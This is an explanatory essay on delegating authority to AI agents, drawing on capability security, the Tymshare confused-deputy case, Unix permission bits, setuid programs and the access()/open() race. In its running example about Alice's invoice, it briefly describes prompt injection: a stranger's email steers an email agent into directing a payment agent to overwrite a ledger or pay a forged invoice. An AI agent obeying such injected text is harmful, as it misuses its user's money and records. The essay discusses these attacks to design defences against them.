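# Delegated authority in multi-agent systems: lessons from Unix, LambdaMOO and capability systems for AI agents

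## What it means to delegate authority

In computer security, delegation means letting another party act on one's behalf with part of one's authority, within limits, with a record of who did what and the option of taking the permission back. For example, an employee pays with a company card up to a set amount, and a driver hands a valet the car key and collects it afterwards. The question arose in computing when several people began to share one machine, and *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues) traces today's difficulties to that moment. Before then, a programmer who brought punched cards to the computer centre had the whole machine to herself, and the designers of the first multi-user systems based their access rules on the same isolation. The report is an undated "Pre-Draft" for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity specifications,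 and its abstract is still a placeholder. Its history is also somewhat oversimplified, since *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already had terms for granting a right, passing it on and revoking it.

Suppose Alice has two AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. Her email agent finds a vendor's invoice for 180 dollars and passes it to her payment agent, which may spend at most 200 dollars with that vendor. The email agent has to read the message and pass on the invoice, but it does not need to move money, delete mail or see a bank statement. The payment agent has to read the invoice and pay this vendor. It should not be able to pay anyone else, raise its own limit or open the rest of the mailbox. Mail also comes from strangers, and a message may contain text that a language model follows as if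 its user had written it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Alice therefore cannot rely on the agents' good behaviour to keep them within these limits.

A principal is a person, program or agent to which a system attributes actions and rights; Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability. Alice is a principal, but each of her agents is one only if the system records its actions under its own name rather than hers. Authority is everything a principal can cause to happen, directly or by asking others. The email agent has no permission to pay, but it can cause a payment by handing over an invoice, so anyone who can steer the email agent can spend some of Alice's money. The scope of a grant is its limits on operations, resources, duration and amount. Attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds, as when Alice, who can spend her whole balance, lets the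 payment agent spend only 200 dollars with one vendor. Revocation means withdrawing a grant after making it.

### Delegation and impersonation

Alice could instead give both agents her bank password. Bucci and colleagues compare this to a night club where each member enters with a secret code. A member who cannot go can give a friend the code, but can later shut the friend out only by changing it, and then the old code stops working for the member too. Nobody can tell from the code which of them came in on a given night. This is impersonation, which means acting with another's credentials so that the system cannot tell the two apart. For delegation, the draft requires that Alice be able to revoke Bob's permission separately from any other grant she has made, and that the system attribute Bob's use of it to Bob.

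The choice looks much the same for digital wallets, the software that stores people's credentials. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegation Details*, a delegate with its own credential leaves an audit trail and can work under enforceable limits, while a delegate that shares the owner's wallet is invisible, which creates a risk of abuse.

Both conditions also apply to a delegation chain, the sequence of grants from the first principal to the one that acts. Suppose Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave, and none of them passes on more authority than they hold. If Dave misuses the permission, Alice doesn't need to know who he is. She knows the request came through her grant to Bob, so she holds Bob responsible. Bob then holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible.

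Bucci and colleagues think that forbidding Bob to pass on his authority makes a system less secure. He can still give Carol his secret, which probably opens more than the one resource, or relay her requests as if they were his own. Either way, the log shows only Bob. Alan Karp, the draft's editor, puts the principle this way in *You've Got the Wrong Use Case* (2026): "Don't prohibit what you can't prevent". The argument holds wherever the parties can talk to each other freely, which is nearly everywhere, though according to the draft the most restrictive environments can prevent relaying and sharing.

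### Two ways to record rights

A system that distinguishes its principals still has to record what each one may do. The usual picture is a table with a row for each principal and a column for each resource. Here Alice has a third agent, which keeps her books, and there are three files: the invoice, a list of vendors with their bank details, and a ledger of payments.

| | Invoice | Vendor list | Ledger |
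|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent | read, write | none | none |
| Payment agent | read | read | write |
| Bookkeeping agent | read | read, write | read |

Each column is an access control list, which is attached to a resource and specifies which principals may do what to it. The ledger's list has two entries, which allow the payment agent to write and the bookkeeping agent to read. Each row contains one agent's capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits specified operations on it (the term does not refer here to an AI model's abilities). The payment agent holds three capabilities, which let it read the invoice, read the vendor list and write to the ledger.

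The nine cells hold the same facts in either direction, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two methods are not equivalent, because the table leaves out how its cells may change and which way the references point. An access control list points from the file to the agents. An agent that wants the file must therefore name it by some separate means, usually a text string such as a path, and any program can produce any string. A capability combines the name and the right, but with an access control list they reach the system separately. This separation allows a failure that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which a program acting for someone else uses its own authority for a request that the requester had no right to make.

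An access control list also needs names for the agents, and somebody has to keep those names current. Miller and colleagues observe that designers of such systems therefore stick to a few stable principals, such as user accounts. In 2003 the three researchers knew of no access control list system that treated each running program as a separate principal, whereas every capability system did.

Access control lists and capabilities also differ in who can grant access. With an access control list, it is usually whoever controls the resource. If Bob can read Alice's file and wants Carol's help with it, he has to ask Alice to add Carol to the list. If Alice is away, he can wait or, more likely, lend Carol his login, which means she impersonates him. If Alice does add Carol, the log records Alice's change but not Bob's request. Someone who holds a capability can pass it on without going through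 the owner.

Neither reading of the table can express the 200-dollar cap, because a cell only permits or refuses an operation such as "write". To enforce the cap, the system has to check the amount at each request, and if the agent may pay more than once, it has to check the running total.

### Ambient authority and least privilege

Most programs never hold or choose a permission. Miller and colleagues call authority ambient when its user exercises it without selecting it. They compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. This is convenient, but the door opens regardless of why the person walked up to it.

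Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) uses the example of saving a file in Microsoft Word. When a user clicks "Save", the operating system checks whether the user may write to the file, but it cannot check whether the user asked for that particular write. The same check would let Word encrypt every document on the disk and demand a ransom, since the user may alter all of those files. In the alternative the essay describes, Word starts with no access to anything. When the user picks a document, the operating system opens it and gives Word a handle to that document alone. The user clicks exactly as before, but Word can damage only that one file.

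Like Word, Alice's email agent can do whatever she can do on her machine if she starts it under her own account, even though the task requires only one invoice. This violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro also want programs to receive authority "just-in-time, not excess authority just-in-case". On that view, the payment agent should get its 200 dollars only when there is a bill to pay.

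### Seven aspects of sharing

Least privilege limits how much authority people hand over, but people also need to be able to hand it over when necessary, and offices and households make this easier than most software does. *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012) retells Karp's story about an emergency in which Marc Stiegler, a researcher at HP Labs, asked him to park Stiegler's car in Karp's garage. Karp could not do it, so he asked a neighbour to, and told the neighbour to get the garage key from Karp's son. This seems ordinary, but almost the same steps would seem absurd if Stiegler had asked Karp to copy a file between their computers and Karp had sent the neighbour to his son for access to Karp's computer account.

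Stiegler worked out what such everyday arrangements have in common. Bucci and colleagues list seven aspects under his name.

| Aspect | What it requires | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Delegating without undue delay | Alice sets up the payment agent's grant herself, without waiting for an administrator. |
| Attenuated | Sharing only part of one's permissions | Alice can spend her whole balance; the agent can spend 200 dollars with one vendor. |
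| Chained | Delegating a permission that came by delegation | The payment agent lets a bank-transfer agent make this one payment of 180 dollars. |
| Composable | Using grants from different sources in one request | The payment agent combines Alice's permission to spend with the email agent's permission to read the invoice. |
| Revocable | Withdrawing a delegated permission | Alice cancels the payment agent's grant and keeps her own access to the account. |
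| Accountable | Assigning a responsible party for each grant | After a wrong payment, Alice can follow the grants from the transfer back to herself. |
| Cross-organisation | Delegating between organisations that neither trust each other nor share information | The vendor's billing service accepts the payment without keeping accounts for Alice's agents. |

Stiegler's own list had six entries and did not include revocation. Karp (2026), in the mailing-list thread *Delegation technologies*, says that Stiegler forgot it. Some of the people who replied doubted that it needed an entry. Mark Miller, one of the three who wrote on capability myths, likes to call revocation "temporal attenuation": Bob has the full permission until Alice shuts it off, so revocation is one more way of giving less. Chris Hibbert replied that in several systems he had used, narrowing a permission was trivial but making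 it revocable took extra work. That seems reason enough to list revocation separately. Email is another reason, because Stiegler and Karp cited it as a system with all six of the original features, yet a sender cannot take back an attachment.

Revocation can also be complicated, as two cases in Karp's slides show. In one, Bob passes his permission from Alice on to Dave before she cancels it. Unless the cancellation also reaches Dave, Bob can keep acting through him, using him as what Karp calls a sock puppet. In the other, Alice and Dave have each given Bob access to the same resource. When Alice withdraws her grant, Bob should keep the access Dave gave him, but a system that records only that Bob has access cannot tell the two grants apart.

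### Why AI agents strain the scheme

Least privilege assumes that someone can list the rights a task needs before it starts. This is feasible with conventional software, because the program spells out its steps, but an AI agent works out its steps as it goes. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants tests for a new piece of software. The agent finds a design document on a shared drive, opens it with a PDF reader, and later commissions a second agent to submit the code to a repository. The drive and the repository have separate permission systems, and nobody fixed the sequence of steps in advance. The number of possible steps is also large. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories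 for just one standard for connecting models to tools.

A user can grant an agent broad authority or have it ask for approval each time. Bucci and colleagues imagine a user who wants an agent to pay bills the day before they are due. The agent must be able to move money to do that, but then it can also put the money into a risky venture. If the agent asks each time instead, they expect the user to consider the first few requests, then click "OK" without reading, and eventually grant a great deal of authority at once to stop the interruptions. Habitat Chronicles describes the same pattern with confirmation boxes in ordinary desktop software, where "yes" is nearly always the right answer and people learn to give it by reflex. Neither source gives figures, but the two accounts agree, and the older one concerns programs far more predictable than these agents.

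An agent may exist for only a few seconds, so an administrator would have to add and delete entries constantly to keep access control lists up to date. Bucci and colleagues do not know what identity should mean for such agents. If a user starts a new agent every hour for the same small job, it is unclear whether that is one principal or twenty-four a day. Ibrahim and Li want each agent to have an identity distinct from its user's and to act only on a delegation from a user. They reject the easier option of letting each agent run under its user's identity, which is again impersonation.

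Even with its own identity, an agent would not be answerable for anything. Bucci and colleagues compare it to a car that runs into the back of another at a traffic light. The driver in front wants to know who was driving, and the other car's serial number is little help. They write that responsibility can lie only with whoever gave the agent its task, or perhaps with the companies that supplied the model and the tools. Later they are less sure, because a harmless request can lead an agent to do something harmful, and blaming the person who typed it seems unfair. They also suggest that tracking responsibility loses nearly all its benefit when nobody can punish the agent. That goes too far, because Alice could still use a record of the chain of delegation to see which grant to withdraw and whose agent to stop using.

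Surapani and colleagues attribute the underlying difficulty to the number of parties involved. The user who asks, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different, so a valid credential does not establish that an action was part of the user's task. They propose that the system check whether it was at every tool call. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

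Nobody can list every operation an agent might perform, so Ibrahim and Li propose limiting the resources it can reach, for instance by letting it edit proposals but not budgets, and reusing the access rules an organisation already has. Alice's grant similarly limits the payment to one vendor and 200 dollars whatever steps the payment agent takes, so she does not need to foresee them. The result can still be wrong, because a forged invoice for 180 dollars in that vendor's name would also fall within the grant.

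## The Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy calls his account of it "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. In the story, a customer types the name of a file that customers have no right to change, and a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, overwrites it. Nobody steals a password or exploits a programming error.

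### How the check passed

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. The compiler was in the directory SYSX, and customers started it with the command "RUN (SYSX)FORT". It ran with the customer's rights, so it could read the customer's source code and write files on the customer's behalf. The customer could also name a file to receive debugging output.

Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in the file (SYSX)STAT. They wrote that file name into the compiler. Ordinary customers could not write to SYSX, so a compiler with only a customer's rights could not have updated the file. The staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory, in this case SYSX. (Unix has a similar device in set-user-ID programs, which run with their owner's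 rights.) SYSX also contained the billing information, in the file (SYSX)BILL.

A customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and entered it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a home files license and BILL was in the compiler's home directory. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing information.

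Later versions often simplify the story by making updates to the billing file part of the compiler's job. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* do this, as do Miller and colleagues, who remark in a footnote that the point is unchanged. Hardy's original includes another mistake, an overly broad license. The compiler did not need access to BILL, and could write to it only because the license covered a whole directory when the job needed one file. Under least privilege, a license for STAT alone would have saved the billing information, but the fault would have remained. A customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics, which Hardy reminds his readers also need protection.

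### Two sources of authority

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. At that time the compiler had only the customer's rights, so the operating system would have refused to open BILL. According to Hardy, the code became wrong when the staff added the license, although nobody had edited it. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it would not have been clear what to change.

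A deputy is a program or agent that acts for others while also holding authority of its own. The compiler, which in Hardy's phrase "serves two masters", was meant to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and the license for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. A request to open a file gave only a name and a kind of access. Both kinds of authority were ambient, and the operating system granted the request if either was enough. The compiler could therefore write to every file that the customer could write to, plus every file in SYSX.

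Karp defines the confused deputy in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Miller started in 2026: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He finds that most people understand this definition, though often only after several tries. It separates the confused deputy from the Trojan horse, which Hardy calls its companion problem. A Trojan horse is a malicious program that misuses the authority of whoever runs it, whereas Tymshare's compiler was not malicious, and the person running it misused the compiler's authority.

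Hardy saw another sign of trouble in the rules for opening files. Every clause that let programs open another category of files made previously secure programs insecure, and every restriction broke programs that people had a right to run. The last time he wrote the rules down, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

### Testing the remedies

A remedy must let the compiler record its statistics in STAT but stop it from writing a customer's debugging output to BILL.

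Hardy considers and rejects three versions of the obvious fix, which is for the compiler to check the file name before using it. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmer wrote the code, and someone with a right to use SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

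Tymshare instead added a system call, a request that a program makes to the operating system, that let the compiler "switch hats". The compiler selected the customer's authority before opening the debugging file, so the attempt to write to BILL failed. It selected its license before opening STAT, so that write succeeded. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and not all authority concerned access to files. Hardy reports that nobody found an obvious way to generalise the call, and that the changes spread through the system. Programmers also had to choose the right authority for each request.

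A third approach, the intersection rule, allows a write only if the customer and the compiler could each make it alone. The attack fails because the customer cannot write to BILL. But the customer cannot write to STAT either, so the compiler can no longer record its statistics. Karp makes the same objection to checking the requester's rights, because the compiler is acting for itself when it updates its log. He adds that letting a deputy find out what a requester is allowed to do can violate an organisation's policy or even the law, and cites HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records.

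Java and Microsoft's .NET adopted a form of the intersection rule called stack inspection. When a program requests a protected resource, the system checks that every function in the current chain of calls has permission to use it. Fournet and Gordon's *Stack Inspection* gives the example of a function that writes to a log file. If an applet, a small program from elsewhere, calls the function, the system blocks the write because the applet has no permission to use files. The function's author therefore has to override the check on its callers. This allows the write, but the author again has to know which writes the function makes for itself and which it makes for a caller, as with Tymshare's hats.

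Hardy's own remedy is to give the compiler a separate capability for each file. The staff install the compiler with a capability to STAT, the customer supplies one for the debugging output, and the compiler writes to each file using that file's capability. A customer who has no capability to BILL cannot direct the debugging output there. Habitat Chronicles quotes Hardy's maxim, "don't separate designation from authority", and comments that it mainly helps people who already understand it. For the compiler, the maxim means that whoever chooses the file must also provide the right to write to it.

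Lecturers now teach the remedy with ordinary tools. In the UT Austin slides, a launcher program opens the debugging file before the compiler starts and passes it a file descriptor, Unix's numbered handle to an open file. The launcher has no right to write to the billing file, BILL, so a request to use BILL as the debugging file fails before the compiler starts. Heiser (2025), in *Object Capabilities*, sketches the compiler in a few lines of code. The compiler keeps a capability to its log in its own variable and receives the capabilities for source and output as arguments. If Alice names the log as her output file, the attempt to open it fails.

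| Remedy | Statistics to STAT (should succeed) | Debugging output to BILL (should fail) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: either authority is enough | succeeds | succeeds | Customers can overwrite any file in SYSX. |
| Checking file names | succeeds | fails only if the check covers BILL | A list of names goes out of date, and a ban on the directory shuts out people with a right to use it. |
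| Switching hats | succeeds | fails | Programs need more than two authorities, over more than files. |
| Intersection rule | fails | fails | The compiler cannot do its own work without an exception. |
| One capability for each file | succeeds | fails | Someone must pass in every file the compiler needs. |

The last difficulty does affect compilers. Matt Rice points out in the 2026 thread that source files usually refer to other files by name, so a compiler needs names more than most programs do. He suggests that the simplest version would receive a table of file names and contents. The compiler could then look up names in the table without being able to open anything else.

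Capabilities don't prevent this mistake if a programmer has the program try each one it holds until one works. Miller and colleagues warn against this, comparing it to trying every key on a ring until one opens the door. A compiler that did this with a file name from a customer could overwrite the billing file again. Hardy adds that people who added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. He reports that systems built entirely on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists and performed very well. He gives no measurements, however, and was by then senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built this way.

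### Why checking identity is not enough

Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access control lists do not solve the problem. One answer is to suppose that the customer names STAT instead of BILL. The compiler then makes two requests to write to STAT, one for its own statistics and one for the customer's debugging output. An access control list checks only the requester, the file and the kind of access, which are the same in both requests. Whatever its entries, it must therefore allow both or deny both, although only the statistics should be written.

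Tyler Close claims in *ACLs Don't* (2009) that access control lists cannot produce correct access decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because information needed for the decision is lost when one principal sends a message to the next. In Hardy's story, for example, the customer sends a file name to the compiler, which passes it to the operating system. The request that reaches the operating system identifies the compiler but not who chose the file. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected Close's paper, and HP Labs published it as a technical report.

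Mao, Li and colleagues (2009) agree with Close that existing mechanisms assume a single principal is responsible for any request, when in fact several may have influenced it. Their conclusion is milder. They want to let owners keep deciding who may use their files, but to change the enforcement so that it identifies a request's true origins. On their view, a system could keep its access lists if it preserved the information about origins that is now lost. Close's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns systems that discard that information.

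### What capabilities prevent and what they leave

Hardy's remedy stops his customer, but it may not stop every attack of this kind. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, examined the question in a small programming language with two alternative sets of rules. Each piece of code runs with an upper limit on its authority, and a policy determines which code may write to which memory location. Under access control, the system checks the code's authority when it writes. Under their capability rules, the system prevents code from ever obtaining a reference that would let it write where the policy forbids. Neither set of rules lets code write directly to a location above its own authority, so the two can differ only when a deputy does the writing.

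To compare them, the researchers needed an exact definition of a confused deputy attack, and they believe theirs was the first. Take a location *r* that an attacker would like to change, and let *F(a)* be the value in *r* after the whole program, deputy included, has finished running with the attacker's code *a* in it. The program is free of attacks on *r* if, for every *a*, at least one of these conditions holds:

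- *F(a′)* = *F(a)* for every other piece of code *a′* that the attacker might have used. The attacker then has no influence over *r*.
- Some code that the attacker runs alone, with only the attacker's authority, also leaves the value *F(a)* in *r*. The attacker then has no need of a deputy.

The attack on BILL violates both. The customer can influence BILL, because different source programs leave different contents in it, but could not have written those contents directly. Rajani and colleagues prove that access control allows this attack and that their capability rules prevent it, because the attacker can never obtain a reference to BILL to pass to the compiler.

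They then give three attacks that capabilities do not prevent. In all three, the deputy already has the reference to the protected location, and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it.

- The deputy copies a value that the attacker controls into the protected location. The researchers compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a web server to write to a database that the attacker could not reach directly.
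- The deputy writes either 41 or 42 to the protected location, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker sets.
- A location that the attacker could write to happens to contain a reference to the protected one from the start. The deputy follows that reference and writes a value of the attacker's choosing.

In the example of Alice's invoice, suppose the payment agent writes a receipt to whichever file the email agent names, and also has the right to write to the ledger. If a stranger's message gets the email agent to name the ledger, the payment agent overwrites it. This is Hardy's attack, and it fails if the email agent has to pass a capability for the file instead of naming it, because the email agent has no capability for the ledger. But passing capabilities correctly doesn't stop a forged invoice that stays within Alice's grant. That case is like the copied value, because the forger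 supplies the amount.

Capabilities do prevent every attack in the model if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. But Rajani and colleagues concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's compiler, for example, would have to give up its reference to STAT, the file where it records usage statistics.

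The definition also causes a problem for STAT, because the statistics describe customers' programs. Customers therefore influence a file that they cannot write to, as the compiler's designers intended. Rajani and colleagues meet the same problem with a bill whose amount depends on the source code. They let the programmer mark such a step as "endorsed", and the definition then ignores it. Someone still has to judge which influence is legitimate, and the proof depends on that judgement being right.

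The researchers use provenance tracking against the remaining attacks. The system labels each value with the owners of the memory locations used to compute it, and refuses to write attacker-influenced values to protected locations. A simpler version tracks only direct copying. It stops the attacks that use the copied value and the leftover reference, but it misses the choice between 41 and 42 because neither number came from the attacker. The full version also tracks which values determined the path through the program, and the researchers prove that it stops every attack their definition covers. However, it takes more resources to run and blocks some harmless programs. It would also stop the compiler from writing to STAT unless the programmer had endorsed that step, which is the same difficulty the intersection rule has. Still, both versions add a record of influence to ordinary access control,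 which supports the milder conclusion of Mao and colleagues.

How far these results count against capabilities depends partly on how one defines a confused deputy. Karp's definition requires the attacker to designate the resource, and he treats failing to clean up malicious input as a different problem. Rajani and colleagues use a wider definition, which includes any influence that the attacker could not have had directly. Miller and colleagues claimed in 2003 only that capabilities prevent one common type, in which a malicious party designates a resource it has no right to, and they granted that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. Rajani and colleagues read them as suggesting that capabilities rule out confused deputies altogether. The formal work confirms the claim about the one type. The wider definition is more useful to Alice because she loses her money whether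 or not the attacker designated the resource.

### The same pattern in a web browser

Close names two attacks on websites that exploit the fault he describes. One is clickjacking, in which a page tricks a visitor into clicking on something that belongs to another site. The other is cross-site request forgery. Suppose Alice logs in to her bank's site, which gives her browser a cookie, a piece of text that identifies her session. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to the bank. She then visits another site, where a script submits a hidden form to the bank ordering a transfer. If neither the bank nor the browser guards against this, the browser sends Alice's cookie with the form, and the bank carries out the other site's order with Alice's authority.

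One defence is the Origin header, a line in which the browser identifies the site a request came from. The security researcher Adam Barth had proposed it as a robust defence. Miller (2009) replied on a web standards group's mailing list that it only moved the problem around, and complained that Barth's paper did not mention the confused deputy. This seems too harsh in the simple case, since the bank can refuse any transfer order that did not come from its own pages. Miller's objection is stronger when a site that the bank trusts sends requests on behalf of its visitors. The header then identifies only the trusted site, so the bank cannot tell from it which visitor chose the payment.

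## Unix: permission bits, set-user-ID programs and the missing delegate

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, who wrote the first version of Unix at Bell Laboratories in about 1969, gave it much shorter rules for opening files than Tymshare's. Linux, macOS and Android still use a form of these rules. They separate one person from another fairly well, but they were never meant to separate Alice from a program she has started, so it is hard for her to delegate anything to that program.

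### How Unix decides an access

Unix gives each user a number, the user ID, and marks each file with the ID of the user who created it. A process, or running program, normally carries the ID of the user who started it. When a process tries to open a file, the system compares the two IDs and then checks the file's permission bits, a few yes-or-no settings stored with the file.

*The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes seven protection bits for each file. Three let the owner read, write or execute the file (run it as a program), and three do the same for everybody else. The seventh, set-user-ID, lets a program run with its owner's rights. Groups had been added by June 1977, when *On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) described eleven bits: read, write and execute for the owner, for members of the file's group and for all other users, plus set-user-ID and a matching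 bit for groups.

The system tests these in a fixed order and stops at the first match. If the process has the owner's ID, only the owner's bits count. Otherwise, if the process belongs to the file's group, only the group's bits count. In all other cases, the bits for others apply. An owner who switches off her own read bit therefore can't read the file until she switches it back on, even if everyone else can.

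Ritchie and Thompson exempted one user, the "super-user" (today usually called root), from the usual limits on files so that programs could back up and restore the whole disk without interference. Three years later Ritchie called the mere notion of such a user a "blemish" on any protection scheme. He also admitted that Unix had not been developed with security in mind "in any realistic sense", and that nearly all its commands had traditionally created files that everyone could read and change.

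The small number of bits was deliberate. Ritchie's patent *Protection of data file contents* (1979, filed in 1973) mentions systems with elaborate lists of who may use which file for what. He thought such lists solved the problem in a general way but were too complex to have caught on.

The bits can express more than one might expect. Suppose an administrator gives each of Alice's three agents its own user ID and puts the payment agent and the bookkeeping agent in one group. These settings then reproduce her whole table of rights:

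| File | Owner | Owner may | Group may | Others may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Email agent | read, write | read | nothing |
| Vendor list | Bookkeeping agent | read, write | read | nothing |
| Ledger | Payment agent | write | read | nothing |

The ledger's permissions work because Unix checks the bits in a fixed order. The payment agent belongs to the group, but as the owner it gets only the owner's bits, so it can write to the ledger but not read it. This restriction is weak because an owner can change the bits on its own file. Each file also has only one group, and the invoice would need two if Alice added one agent that may only read it and another that may only write to it. Many current systems therefore also allow a longer access control list.

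### What the bits leave out

The example depends on the administrator. If Alice starts the agents herself, all three run under her user ID, and the system applies the same bits to each of them. *The murky issue of changing process identity*, a 2008 article by Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner, describes the normal case, in which a program may do whatever the person who runs it may do. The email agent could therefore stop Alice's other programs or change her password. Any program it starts inherits her ID.

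Alice can't get around this by making a weaker user for the email agent. Kim and Zeldovich point out in *Making Linux Protection Mechanisms Egalitarian with UserFS* that an ordinary Unix user cannot create user IDs. A developer who wants part of a program to run with fewer rights must first get the program more rights, because only root can set up the weaker identity.

Bob also can't pass his permission to read Alice's file on to Carol, a limit Unix shares with other access control lists. Only the owner or root can change the permission bits, and normally only an administrator changes the group's membership. Bob can share a copy, but Alice doesn't know about it and can't withdraw it, and it goes out of date when she edits the original. A copy also doesn't help if Carol needs to write to Alice's file.

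The system also does not record on whose behalf a process acts. If the email agent deletes a message while running as Alice, the only identity available to the kernel, the core of the operating system, is Alice's user ID.

### Set-user-ID: lending authority through a program

Ritchie did provide one way to lend authority. His patent starts with a file that records how much computer time each user has consumed. Users should be able to look up their own usage and nobody else's, but a read bit applies to the whole file. In his solution, the file's owner supplies a program that reads the file and returns only the requesting user's data.

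The patent illustrates this with two users, TED (ID 18) and BOB (ID 33). BOB owns a data file that only he may open and a program that everyone may run. He has switched on the program's set-user-ID bit. When TED runs the program, the process keeps 18 as its real user ID, which identifies the person who started it. Its effective user ID, which the system uses to decide accesses, becomes 33. The program can now read and write BOB's data file, and it can check the real ID to determine that it is working for TED. When the program ends, TED's effective ID is 18 again.

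Any user can set the set-user-ID bit on their own program without an administrator, and the program can enforce any limit a programmer can code. Ritchie's 1977 example is a game that keeps a file of high scores, which players should be able to change only by playing. Alice could use such a program to enforce her spending cap, which permission bits can't express. Suppose the payment agent has its own user ID. Alice writes a program that accepts an invoice, checks the vendor and the 200-dollar cap, and then pays with bank credentials from a file that only she can read. She sets the program's set-user-ID bit and lets the agent run it. The agent can then make the payment without seeing the credentials.

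Alice lends the program too much authority. While it runs, it can open every file she can, including her mail and photographs, and only its own code confines it to the payment. The license Tymshare gave its compiler was narrower, covering only one directory. A set-user-ID program has all of its owner's authority, which for root means access to the whole machine.

Ritchie describes an earlier version of the Unix mail command, which he calls "rather dumb". It belonged to the superuser and had its set-user-ID bit set, so that people could receive mail in directories that others couldn't write to. Anyone could have it mail them someone else's private file. Worse, a user could make a mailbox name refer to the system's password file and then mail that file a line that let him log in as the superuser. The command was a confused deputy, and Ritchie wrote about it in about the year of Tymshare's accident,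 eleven years before Hardy published the name.

The two user IDs are also the closest thing Unix has to a record of delegation, since they show who ran the program and whose authority it is using. But they record only one step. If Alice runs a set-user-ID program of Bob's, and that program starts one of Carol's, the process ends up with Alice's real ID and Carol's effective ID. Neither ID identifies Bob, although his program determined what Carol's program was asked to do.

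### The race between access() and open()

A set-user-ID program should open a file for its user only if that user could have opened it without the program. In 1979, Unix added a system call, access(), for this check. The ordinary call for opening a file, open(), checks permissions using the effective user ID, which in a set-user-ID program is the program owner's. The access() call uses the real user ID, which is that of the user running the program. A program could therefore call access() to check whether its user may read a file, then call open() if the user had permission.

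Both access() and open() take a file name, and the file that name refers to can change between the two calls. Suppose an attacker runs the program and gives it the name of a harmless file of his own, so the access() check succeeds. Before the program calls open(), the attacker makes the same name refer to a protected file. The program then uses its owner's authority to open a file that access() never checked.

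Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, trace this fault to a 1993 security advisory about xterm, a widely used terminal program, and believe attackers had used it earlier. They also prove that adding more checks can't reliably fix it. Their proof assumes that a program can test its user's rights only by file name, that no such test also returns a fixed reference to the file, and that the attacker can win every race. The attacker then puts the harmless file in place just before each test and the protected one just after it. Because every test finds the harmless file and every other operation finds the protected one, comparing the results reveals no inconsistency.

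In practice an attacker doesn't win every race. When Dean and Hu attacked a program of their own on a 500 MHz machine running FreeBSD, a version of Unix, they succeeded 14 times in a million attempts. On a Sun workstation from the early 1990s they succeeded 1,316 times in a million, probably because a slower processor executes fewer instructions before the system switches to another program. They proposed to lower the odds further by repeating the two calls and checking that each open() returned the same file. With *k* repetitions the attacker has to win at least 2*k* + 1 races, so if the attacker wins each one independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability of about *p*^(2*k*+1). For *p* = 1/100 and two repetitions, that is one in ten billion. Real races are not independent, as Dean and Hu conceded, and other researchers soon broke both the scheme and a stronger,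 randomised version of it.

The Linux manual's *access(2)* page now advises programmers to avoid the call for this purpose. It recommends that the program temporarily set its effective user ID to its user's ID and then call open(), which is the same approach as Tymshare's hat-switching. The system then checks and opens the file in a single step, with the authority of the person who named it.

### Giving up borrowed authority

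To switch between its owner's authority and its user's, a set-user-ID program makes system calls that change the process's user ID, and these calls have themselves been a source of errors. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) examined them in Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD. In early Unix, a program that gave up root's authority could not get it back, so a program that would need it later had to keep it throughout. Different branches of Unix solved this differently. One added a third user ID to each process, the saved user ID, from which the process can later restore its authority. To give up authority permanently, a process must therefore remove the privileged ID from all three.

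The standard call for this, setuid(), does not always do so:

| Effective user ID before the call | Linux and Solaris | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| root | changes all three IDs | changes all three IDs |
| any other user | changes only the effective ID | changes all three IDs |

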